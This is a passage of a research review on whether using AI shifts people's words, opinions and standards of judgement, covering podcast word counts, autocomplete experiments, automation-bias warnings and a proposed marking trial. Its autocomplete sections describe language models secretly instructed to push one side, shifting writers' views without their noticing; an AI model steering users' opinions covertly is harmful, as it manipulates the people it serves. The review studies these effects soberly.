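General readers and readers trained in writing can judge AI writing differently. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to compare short literary passages by trained writers and by AI, without telling them which was which. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, 516 general readers chose its passage for quality 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing chose it only about a quarter of the time, going by the reported odds ratio. When the researchers trained the AI on a particular author's books, both groups preferred its passages, at 70% and 58%.

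Raters' preferences also depend on the kind of text and what they know about it. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific text revised by a language model, mainly because it was clearer and more exciting. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people had little preference between unlabeled human and AI texts, but preferred whichever text was labeled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. A rater could therefore choose the same texts as the models in a blind comparison and still say that she prefers human writing.

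None of this shows that people learned the preference from AI. General readers may always have liked clear, conventional prose, and models may have learned to produce it from human ratings.

### Does using AI strengthen it?

The closest test comes from peer review at machine-learning conferences. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word patterns to estimate which texts a language model had helped to write. At one conference, reviewers who used AI scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

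Paper quality, rather than a shared taste for machine-written text, seems to explain why AI-assisted reviews appeared to favour AI-assisted papers. These reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Once Sharma and colleagues accounted for quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews did not specially favour AI-assisted papers. Reviews written entirely by AI were worse at separating strong papers from weak ones, similar to how marking tools bunch essay scores in the middle.

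Even a real preference in these reviews would not have established carry-over. Some reviewers may have asked the AI for a verdict and others only for help with wording. To find out whether using AI had changed the reviewers' own taste, researchers would need reviews that the same people later wrote without it.

Kirk and colleagues followed the same 530 people from 2023 to 2025, as the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence against a large change in what people say they want from AI, but seeing their old statements may have encouraged them to agree. They could also have kept the same stated preferences while giving more weight to length or polish when they compared answers. Their ratings from the two years can't show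 whether this happened, because they were rating answers from different models.

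## Does AI style pass into people's language, opinions and taste?

A rater who starts to prefer long, smooth answers has changed her taste. People who use AI may also pick up its words or its opinions, and evidence of one change is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Suppose the English teacher spends a year with a tool that both marks and writes. She might start telling pupils to "delve into" Lady Macbeth's motives, or come to favour standardised tests more, and still give the smooth, empty essay a four. Her standard has changed only if she now gives smooth prose more weight when she judges an essay.

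### From a chatbot to a conversation

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether people later use a chatbot's words when talking to others. They had 97 people on an American university campus use ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either warm or formal. An experimenter then interviewed each participant face to face about the task for about five minutes, without knowing which version they had used.

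People who have just answered the same complaints will share some vocabulary anyway. To account for this, the researchers compared each participant's utterances with the text their own chatbot had written and with text the other version had written for someone else. The versions differed in wording, with "sorry" appearing in the warm chatbot's text for 35 participants and in the formal one's for only three. On average, each utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other version (p = 0.02).

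That is about one extra word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but their averages don't support this. Their regression, which adjusts for utterance length and differences between speakers, gives a rise of 16%, or about half a word. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 36%.

The comparison doesn't measure any influence that both versions of the chatbot had, so the full influence could be larger. But some of the overlap may not be a habit of speech. The interviewers asked how a customer service team should answer complaints, and someone who had just sent five apologetic replies might mention saying sorry. She could have picked up a word from the chatbot or an idea of what good service is. Asking her to rate replies that other people wrote would help show which.

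In a second experiment, 20 teams (69 people in all) spent 40 minutes on a video call working out which treasure chests in a puzzle were cursed. An AI called the "Puzzle Master" joined each team and played recorded messages at fixed times. Its hints were either helpful or unhelpful, and its voice was either human or robotic. The researchers tracked how often each team used the AI's term for an object before and after hearing it, and compared this with objects the AI had not just mentioned.

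Teams' use of the AI's names for the objects central to the puzzle rose by 15 percentage points when the AI was helpful and sounded human, and by 6 when it was helpful and sounded robotic. When the AI was unhelpful, use of its names rose by 11 points if it sounded human and fell by 1 if it sounded robotic. Riedl and colleagues write that teams with an unhelpful AI were unaffected, but their own estimates support this only for the robotic voice. Each figure comes from five teams, so these estimates are rough.

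Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not regard it as a team member. But a shared name for a strange symbol is useful whoever suggests it, and the AI kept speaking throughout the session, so the interviews are better evidence of carry-over, even though they took place right after people used the chatbot.

### "Delve" in podcasts

Chatbots use some words unusually often, the best known being "delve". A rise in these words in writing is weak evidence that people have absorbed them, because a chatbot may have written the text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for them in unscripted speech instead. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. To exclude scripted shows, the researchers kept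 only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier trained on human ratings labelled the speech spontaneous.

To identify words that chatbots tend to add, researchers had GPT models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then compared how often each word appeared before and after the edit. Editing by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, multiplied the odds that a scientific abstract contained "delve" by about 380.

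Next they estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They excluded words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses, as well as the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They then chose the 100 remaining words whose use had most closely tracked that of "delve" over the previous six years, and weighted them so that their combined use best matched its past use. Economists call this weighted combination a *synthetic control*. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below the synthetic control.

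| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in the use of "delve" on science and technology podcasts has a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, and none departed from its own forecast as sharply as "delve" did. The rise on education podcasts was less certain (p = 0.06), and sports podcasters used the word slightly less than forecast.

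The pattern extended beyond "delve". Yakura and colleagues examined the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, the top 1% of those they scored. After ChatGPT's release, the use of 28 of these words accelerated relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly slowed. The increases in the use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" lasted.

The later decline in the use of "delve" has at least two possible causes. People may have stopped encountering it, because OpenAI's newer models use the word much less, and GPT-5 uses it less than human authors do. Speakers may also have started to avoid it because, by 2024, it was widely known as a sign of AI writing.

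### Were the words already rising?

A word that became more common after ChatGPT's release may already have been rising in use. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) has this problem. It used a smaller collection of 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, and compared episodes from before 2022, mostly from 2019 to 2021, with episodes from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words associated with AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Use of these words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of 87 of their synonyms rose by 3%, which could be chance.

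Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them by a statistically significant amount, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. One of the five, "align", may have risen because podcasters were talking about aligning AI with human values. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura's estimate, but this was a rise from about 30 occurrences to 50 and was not statistically significant.

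The mix of speakers changed too. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast in both periods, but episode lengths varied. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so some of the change in language may reflect how he and his guests talk.

The larger problem is that comparing two periods can't show whether a word's use jumped suddenly or rose steadily. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were becoming more common in writing before 2022, and that ChatGPT may have amplified an existing trend. Their comparison with synonyms helps to rule out a change of topic, since people who discuss research more should also say "investigate" more. But if speakers replaced "investigate" with "delve", comparing the two words would exaggerate the rise in "delve".

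Yakura's method accounts for earlier trends better, because the synthetic control has to match six years of a word's history. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. On average, the use of words typical of chatbots accelerated only after the real release date. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show where any particular podcaster picked up a word. She may have used ChatGPT herself, read reports written with its help, or heard the word from a colleague.

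### Choosing between "cup" and "mug"

To test whether a chatbot's word choice causes individual speakers to change theirs, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played twelve rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For certain things, the chatbot always used the same one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After each round, participants described the picture aloud.

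They then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures for an imagined future player, this time without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

This experiment tested participants unaided, and the random assignment rules out earlier trends. The result is modest, because people also pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as comparable in size to the one found between human speakers. The experiment had no human partner to compare with the chatbot, and it ended within minutes. Participants had also said many of the words aloud during the game, so some were repeating their own words as much as the chatbot's.

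The podcasts and the experiment partly support each other. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which ordinary word comes to mind first, and the podcasts suggest that something similar happened with rarer words among many speakers over more than a year. Neither shows a change in how people judge each other's language.

### Autocomplete and opinions

Using an AI's arguments may change a person's own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards.

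When a writer argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer, so the researchers kept it to its assigned side by inserting a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They deliberately chose such a strong bias to find out whether this kind of influence was possible. An ordinary autocomplete tool may steer writers less persistently, because it mostly continues what they have begun.

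Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, with Jakesch and other colleagues, followed this up in two experiments published in 2026 (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, while another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Afterwards, the opinions of the group that received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale.

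A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without assistance. Their opinions moved less than those of the people who had the suggestions, so information alone does not explain the whole effect. But the comparison doesn't prove that writing with an AI made the difference, because the list appeared once, before people began, while the suggestions kept appearing and continued what the writer had just typed.

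About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too, so copying can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because these people chose not to use the suggestions and may already have differed from the rest.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks in advance, which makes a shift easier to trace. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who received its suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's, while people who wrote alone did not.

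### How an ignored suggestion could still matter

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after a session with the same kind of opinionated autocomplete, replaying the session to prompt their memories. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often hadn't finished working out what they thought when a suggestion appeared. They switched to deciding whether they agreed with it, then developed the idea in their own words. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

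Bhat and colleagues found in the logs that essays were more likely to cover a topic if the AI had suggested it, even after accounting for the text that writers accepted directly. Writers' own plans could explain part of this link, because the model continues what a person has typed, and someone who is about to discuss cyberbullying will tend to get suggestions about it. But the interviews make it plausible that writers can take a topic from the AI even when they reject every sentence it offers.

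Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't identify why the writing changed people's attitudes, and listed three possibilities. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may have inferred their opinion from their own essay, as an outsider would. Or the AI's arguments may have been the easiest to recall when they took the survey. If the last is right, the effect might fade quickly, but nobody in these experiments was asked again weeks later. The persuasive chatbots described earlier lost most of their effect within months.

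### Why did the warnings fail?

In the second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the AI was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor and one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

A warning about biased suggestions works only if people can spot the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Because the bias lies in which arguments are suggested, a reader can accept this one as fair and still not notice that none of the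 suggestions support the opposite view.

A debriefing comes even later, after the writer has filled an essay with reasons. She learns that the AI was biased, but not which of those reasons she would have thought of alone or what she would have concluded without it.

Warnings about AI sometimes work. They reduced errors in a diagnosis task where people could check the AI's answer against a simple rule. They may also work better against an AI that argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of an economic misconception over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. People in a conversation know which arguments came from the AI and can discount them, which is harder when autocomplete has put those arguments into their own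 essay.

Like the persuasion studies, the autocomplete experiments measured people's opinions on issues, not the standards they use to judge cases. An opinion could still change a standard. For example, a teacher who had written in praise of clear prose with an AI's help might then give clarity more weight in her marking.

### Does AI make people more alike?

If millions of people absorbed the same model's words and arguments, they should become more alike. Some research on writing is consistent with this. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more stock phrases. Other studies have found that people who develop ideas with generative AI collectively produce a less varied set of ideas.

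Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or trousers, after seeing six example ideas. In the control condition, all six came from people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label. The human examples were the latest answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed down a chain of 20 people.

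The researchers measured diversity by using a language model to turn each idea into a point in space, with similar ideas close together, and taking the typical distance between points. Ideas were further apart in both conditions with many AI examples than in the control. The effect sizes were 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every distance in one group exceeds every distance in the other. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect.

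This seems to be because the AI brought in ideas from outside a group that was starting to repeat itself. In the control condition, where people built on each other's answers, the distance between ideas fell by about 0.4 points with each turn (on a scale that multiplies distances by 100). With many AI examples, the distance rose slightly, by less than 0.2 points a turn.

However, the ideas were no more creative. A version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings scored their originality, and the scores did not differ between the conditions. Its scores correlate well with human ones (0.81), but they might not reflect an improvement that people would see.

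These results are compatible with the studies that found less diversity, because the people in those studies used AI differently. Ashkinaze's volunteers saw a list of finished ideas and then wrote their own, while people using autocomplete get a suggested next sentence whenever they pause. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this kind of active use may reduce variety while merely seeing AI ideas increases it.

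Whether the same AI model reduces or increases variety in people's writing also depends on how they would have written without it. Suppose thirty pupils write about *Macbeth* at home using the same autocomplete tool. Without it, they would have had thirty separate starting points, so the shared suggestions can easily make their essays more alike. If the class had instead discussed the play first and all settled on ambition, a list of AI suggestions on the board might lead some of them to write about sleep or childlessness.

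Ideas can also become more varied while wording becomes more alike. The answers in Ashkinaze's study were short, and the measure was designed to capture their meaning rather than their wording. Thirty pupils could pick thirty different themes and still write about them in the same tidy paragraphs. A teacher who worries that AI is narrowing her pupils' work would need to look at both their ideas and their wording.

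### Does using a style mean liking it?

There is much less evidence on taste than on words or opinions. A direct test would have people rate prose, images or ideas without knowing their source, randomly assign some of them to use AI for a while, then take the AI away and have everyone rate new examples. None of the experiments on speech, autocomplete or brainstorming did this. Language models tend to choose machine-written text over human-written text, but that doesn't show whether their users learn to do the same.

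Researchers can count words in podcasts far more easily than they can measure what podcasters enjoy, but growing use of a style doesn't necessarily show growing approval. People use language they don't particularly like for many reasons, and the simplest is that it saves work. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), AI models wrote paragraphs on political questions for 1,501 British adults, based on the participants' own ratings, notes or drafts. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were small.

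Participants may have left the other 77% of paragraphs alone because they thought them well written, because they thought them clumsy but accurate, or because they didn't care enough to retype them. The instruction was about their opinions, so it was reasonable to leave dull prose alone if it made the right point. If such paragraphs spread across the internet, AI style would become more common without anyone's taste changing.

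A person may also use a word because it comes to mind first. At the end of Yakura's experiment, participants saw each object again and chose which of the two words they preferred for it. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without any influence. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing taste after people stop using the AI. The gap between the two words was smaller here (63% to 37%) than when participants spoke freely (58% to 23%), which fits the idea that part of the change was in which word came to mind, not which one they preferred.

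Even the 63% doesn't clearly show that participants liked the words. They had been hearing and saying them for several minutes, and a familiar word is easier to pick. They were also choosing a label for a cup, so little depended on their choice. Judging which of two essays is better written involves rhythm, clarity and originality, among other things, and a person could adopt a chatbot's nouns without changing how she weighs any of these.

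People's taste can also change without changing how they write or speak. A writer may come to enjoy a chatbot's smooth paragraphs but avoid writing that way in case readers suspect her of cheating. Podcasters may have started saying "delve" less for the same reason, or they may have grown sick of the word. Word counts can't show which explanation is right.

Growing tired of a style is also a change of taste, and it could affect marking. A teacher who has read thousands of AI-written paragraphs may start to give less weight to polish and mark down pupils who write smoothly without AI. In an experiment, hiding the source of each text would not fully prevent this effect on ratings, because someone who knows the style can recognise it without a label. Researchers would need to ask participants which texts they thought were AI-written, then check whether their ratings depended on those guesses.

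Ashkinaze's data might allow a rough first test of whether exposure to AI ideas changes people's taste. Before writing their own idea, participants ranked the examples by creativity, and in some conditions these included unlabelled ideas from ChatGPT. Each person could do up to five rounds under different conditions in a random order, so the researchers could check whether people ranked unlabelled AI ideas higher after a round full of them. The result would be harder to interpret because participants learned after each round how closely their ranking matched that of the GPT-3 scoring model. Anyone whose taste moved towards the model's might have been responding to that feedback.

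## Can the effect be prevented?

Most remedies for automation bias aim to stop people from following bad advice. This could also protect their later judgements, since people who never accept a machine's mistake have less reason to repeat it. But a remedy may work only while the advice is on the screen, or only afterwards, so researchers have to test it in both situations. In 2026, Vicente and Matute did this with a warning, the easiest remedy to apply.

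### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Three experiments used the tissue-sample task, in which the AI always mislabels one type of sample and stops providing labels partway through.

In Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group got no figure. In Experiment 2, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people, including a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

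| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Experiment 2 is the best evidence that a warning can reduce carry-over. Warned participants made significantly fewer errors than unwarned participants over the whole session, and the gap was as large after the AI was removed as while they had it.

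The results of the other two experiments are less clear. In Experiment 1, the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. The two groups that saw a figure did not differ reliably, although Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy.

In Experiment 3, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still infer that the warning protected people, because after the AI was removed, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. But the warned group's error rate was also more than twice that of people who had never used the AI (15% against 6%). This difference was significant (p = 0.04) only before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

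In all three experiments, however, the warned groups had lower error rates than the unwarned groups after the AI was gone, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. The combined reduction is about 12 points (95% interval 6 to 17), based on a rough calculation from the published averages. In Experiment 3, the only one with a group that never had the AI, the warning removed about half of the carried-over error. It helped much less while the AI was on, when warned people made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

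The warnings had no detectable effect on generalisation. In Experiment 2, people who were warned classified 59% of the ambiguous 50/50 samples the AI's way, while people who were not warned did so for 66%. This difference could be due to chance.

A warning takes seconds to read, and in Experiment 1 it did not make people less accurate on the samples the AI got right. But a warning can still do harm if the tool is good. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

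The warnings probably did not work by teaching people how often the AI failed. The students who got no figure estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups did, and they followed it the most. To resist a tool's mistakes, a person needs to know which cases it gets wrong. For example, a school could tell its teachers that the marking tool overrates smooth prose. That would be more useful than an error rate, but none of these experiments tested a warning that specific.

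### Why did warnings fail with autocomplete?

Warnings did not reduce the shift in opinion among people who wrote with biased autocomplete. One hypothesis is that a warning helps only when people can check the AI's answer against evidence in front of them. Someone who doubts an AI's label on a tissue sample can look at the cells again, but a writer cannot see which arguments an autocomplete tool never suggests.

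The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The two kinds of experiment also differed in other ways, such as whether people wrote an essay of their own. In Experiment 3, the samples were easy to check, yet people who had been warned followed the AI almost as often as people who had not.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could vary how easily people can check the AI within a single task. Everyone would see the same tissue samples with the same faulty labels, but half could look at each sample for as long as they liked, while the other half would see it for half a second. Half of each group would get a warning, and everyone would then classify new samples alone. If the hypothesis is right, the warning should reduce later errors more among people who had time to look. Samples are harder to judge when seen briefly, so each viewing time would also need a comparison group that never had the AI.

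### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the teacher writes down a score of four before seeing the tool's seven, the seven cannot have influenced the four. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether this order affects how much people follow the AI. In their study, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care doctors diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

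The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. It may have affected how many people deferred completely, meaning that they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Among the public, the share who did so was 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, when the suggestion came with a written explanation. The measure is crude because the AI was wrong on only two or three of each person's 12 images, and someone who would have missed those anyway still counts as deferring completely.

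*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, makes a stronger case for judging first than these figures provide. The best order may also depend on the task. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner et al., 2025) compared ways of combining human and AI judgements in several areas of medicine and found that none was best in all of them.

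Judging before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent carry-over. Glickman and Sharot's participants always judged the faces first, and those first judgements still drifted towards the AI's. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so judging first may have slowed the drift or sped it up. It could have sped it up because seeing the AI disagree straight after committing to an answer works like feedback.

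The drawback is that the teacher has to mark every essay in full, so the tool saves her no time. But the school gets a record of her own marks, which it can use to see whether her marking is changing.

### Pauses and prompts

Software can also make people wait before it shows its advice, or ask them for a reason before they accept it. Designers call these features cognitive forcing functions. Vicente and Matute cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that such features can reduce over-reliance on AI. That finding is about whether people follow the advice they are given, and a pause might not protect their later judgements. A teacher could spend the pause studying the tool's reasoning and so learn its standard more thoroughly.

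Which choice takes extra effort also matters. People rejected fewer of an AI's figures when Beck and colleagues made them type in a correction for each rejection. A school that wants teachers to question the tool should therefore ask them for a reason whether they accept a score or change it. Even a 30-second pause on each of sixty essays adds half an hour.

### Explanations

An explanation should help people spot a bad answer, but it can also make that answer more convincing. Xu and colleagues compared four displays. The table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed when people saw the AI's suggestion.

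| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, the explanations still gave the largest overall gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the plain prediction). If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanations would do worse than the plain prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

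The doctors kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. They gained most from the plain prediction and least from the written explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

Other evidence is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which AI recommendations without reasons improved people's screening decisions. The same recommendations with written reasons did not, although people followed them more often. The content of the explanation may matter. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. Unlike a justification of a tool's answer, which gives people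 a reason to agree, an explanation of how the tool may be unfair helps them question it.

A more radical design gives people evidence but no recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others had a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. It gave them a recommendation, a recommendation with extra information, or only tools for exploring the evidence.

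Accuracy was about the same in every group, but recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present. The threshold *c* was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation and by 0.34 with an explanation added. With evidence alone it was lower by 0.09, which could be chance. Given the uncertainty in each figure, 0.09 and 0.19 are too close to show that evidence alone is better than a plain recommendation. A lower threshold was not necessarily a fault, because people working alone were very strict (*c* was about 1.16) and probably missed many real themes.

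People given evidence alone took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation. The AI stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone kept the lower threshold without it. None of these explanation studies tested people on new cases without AI. An explanation could plausibly make carry-over worse, because it gives people a rule to remember as well as an answer.

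### Showing advice on only some cases

A tool could withhold its advice when that advice is likely to mislead. Agarwal and colleagues' results support this as a way to limit the harm from following AI advice, because the AI's predictions reduced the radiologists' accuracy mainly when those predictions were uncertain. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) also cites a study of this approach, called "artificial intelligence suppression", as a way to reduce automation bias.

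Whether withholding advice reduces carry-over may depend on which advice the tool withholds. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, the AI's error seemed to carry over more when a larger share of its advice was wrong. The tool would reduce that share by withholding doubtful advice, but not by withholding advice at random. People would spend more time on the cases without advice, and they might treat silence as approval, as the students in the flight simulator did. The marking tool would therefore need to display "not assessed" rather than a blank.

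Another option is to give partial help on every case. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reanalyses an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics classes. Some practised with an ordinary version of GPT, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some without AI. On an exam without AI a few minutes later, students who had used the ordinary version scored about five points lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those without AI. Neither the five-point gap nor the difference between the two versions was statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for the small number of classrooms. The exam also measured mathematical skill rather than a standard of judgement, so the result is only a hint that the form of help matters.

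### Unaided cases with known answers

If the teacher's standard has drifted, she is unlikely to notice by herself. She might find out if she regularly marked a few essays without the tool and then compared her marks with those agreed on by a panel of examiners. The feedback could come before the new standard became a habit.

The closest test is Cabitza and Vicente's experiment, in which medical students who got feedback on every practice case did better on later unaided cases with a hidden sign. The size of their lead over students who had seen only the AI's advice is uncertain (95% interval 0.5 to 15 points), and they may simply have become more willing to answer "positive". The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth rather than at random. The experiment tested whether students learned a useful sign, not whether feedback corrects a mistake people have learned from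 an AI.

Timing may also matter, because practising alone before using the AI did not make people in the tissue-sample experiments harder to mislead. A school therefore probably can't rely on a single training day before the tool arrives. If the teacher marked six essays out of sixty unaided, she would lose the time the tool saves on those six, and the panel would have to spend time too. The method also requires a panel that can agree. The five human markers of the Durham physics essays hardly agreed at all, so they could not have supplied useful answers.

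### Blind second marking

A second teacher could mark some of the essays without seeing the tool's score or the first teacher's mark, so neither could influence her marks on those essays. This would not prevent the first teacher's standard from changing, and it could reveal the change only if the second teacher had not picked up the same standard.

The evidence for using a second marker who can't see the AI's output is indirect. In Skitka's flight simulator, having a second person made little difference to how often people followed the aid or overlooked things it had missed, but both people could see the aid's messages. The experiment also did not test people without the aid afterwards. Marking everything twice doubles the work, while marking a random tenth twice adds about 10%. That sample is enough to find a drift across a whole class but not to correct every pupil's mark.

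### Is awareness enough for the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on awareness. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require providers to show that this improves anyone's judgment.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that this could encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. It suggests that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring some human error to giving machines more power over decisions. If a marking tool is more accurate than the teacher, that choice would leave her pupils with less accurate marks.

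The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 for tools whose marks count towards a final result, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applies, so organisations must take measures to help staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

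Vicente and Matute's general warning is close to the awareness Article 14 describes. Their results suggest that giving this warning is worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and probably reduces carry-over. But it seems not to be enough, because warned people still made many more errors with the AI than people working alone, and they probably still repeated the AI's mistake to some extent afterwards.

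Awareness also can't help a teacher who has come to agree with the tool's standard, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check how she marks without the tool.

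## How should spillover be tested in a classroom or a workplace?

To find out whether a marking tool has changed how teachers judge, researchers need to take it away after weeks of use and compare those teachers with others who worked without it. None of the marking experiments so far has done both.

A trial built for the purpose could have four steps:

1. Every teacher marks the same 20 archived essays out of ten, without AI.
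2. The researchers randomly assign each school to one of three groups: no AI, a harsh AI or a lenient AI.
3. For six weeks, the teachers mark ten more archived essays a week. Two of the groups see their AI's score beside each essay, and the third sees only the essay.
4. Everyone marks 20 new essays without AI straight afterwards, and another 20 a month later.

The essays come from past years, so their grades are final, and a panel of examiners has agreed on a mark for each. The harsh AI shows the panel's mark minus one, and the lenient AI shows it plus one. The two tools therefore rank the essays identically and are wrong by the same amount. (The researchers leave out essays at the very ends of the scale, where there is no room to add or subtract.)

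### What each step rules out

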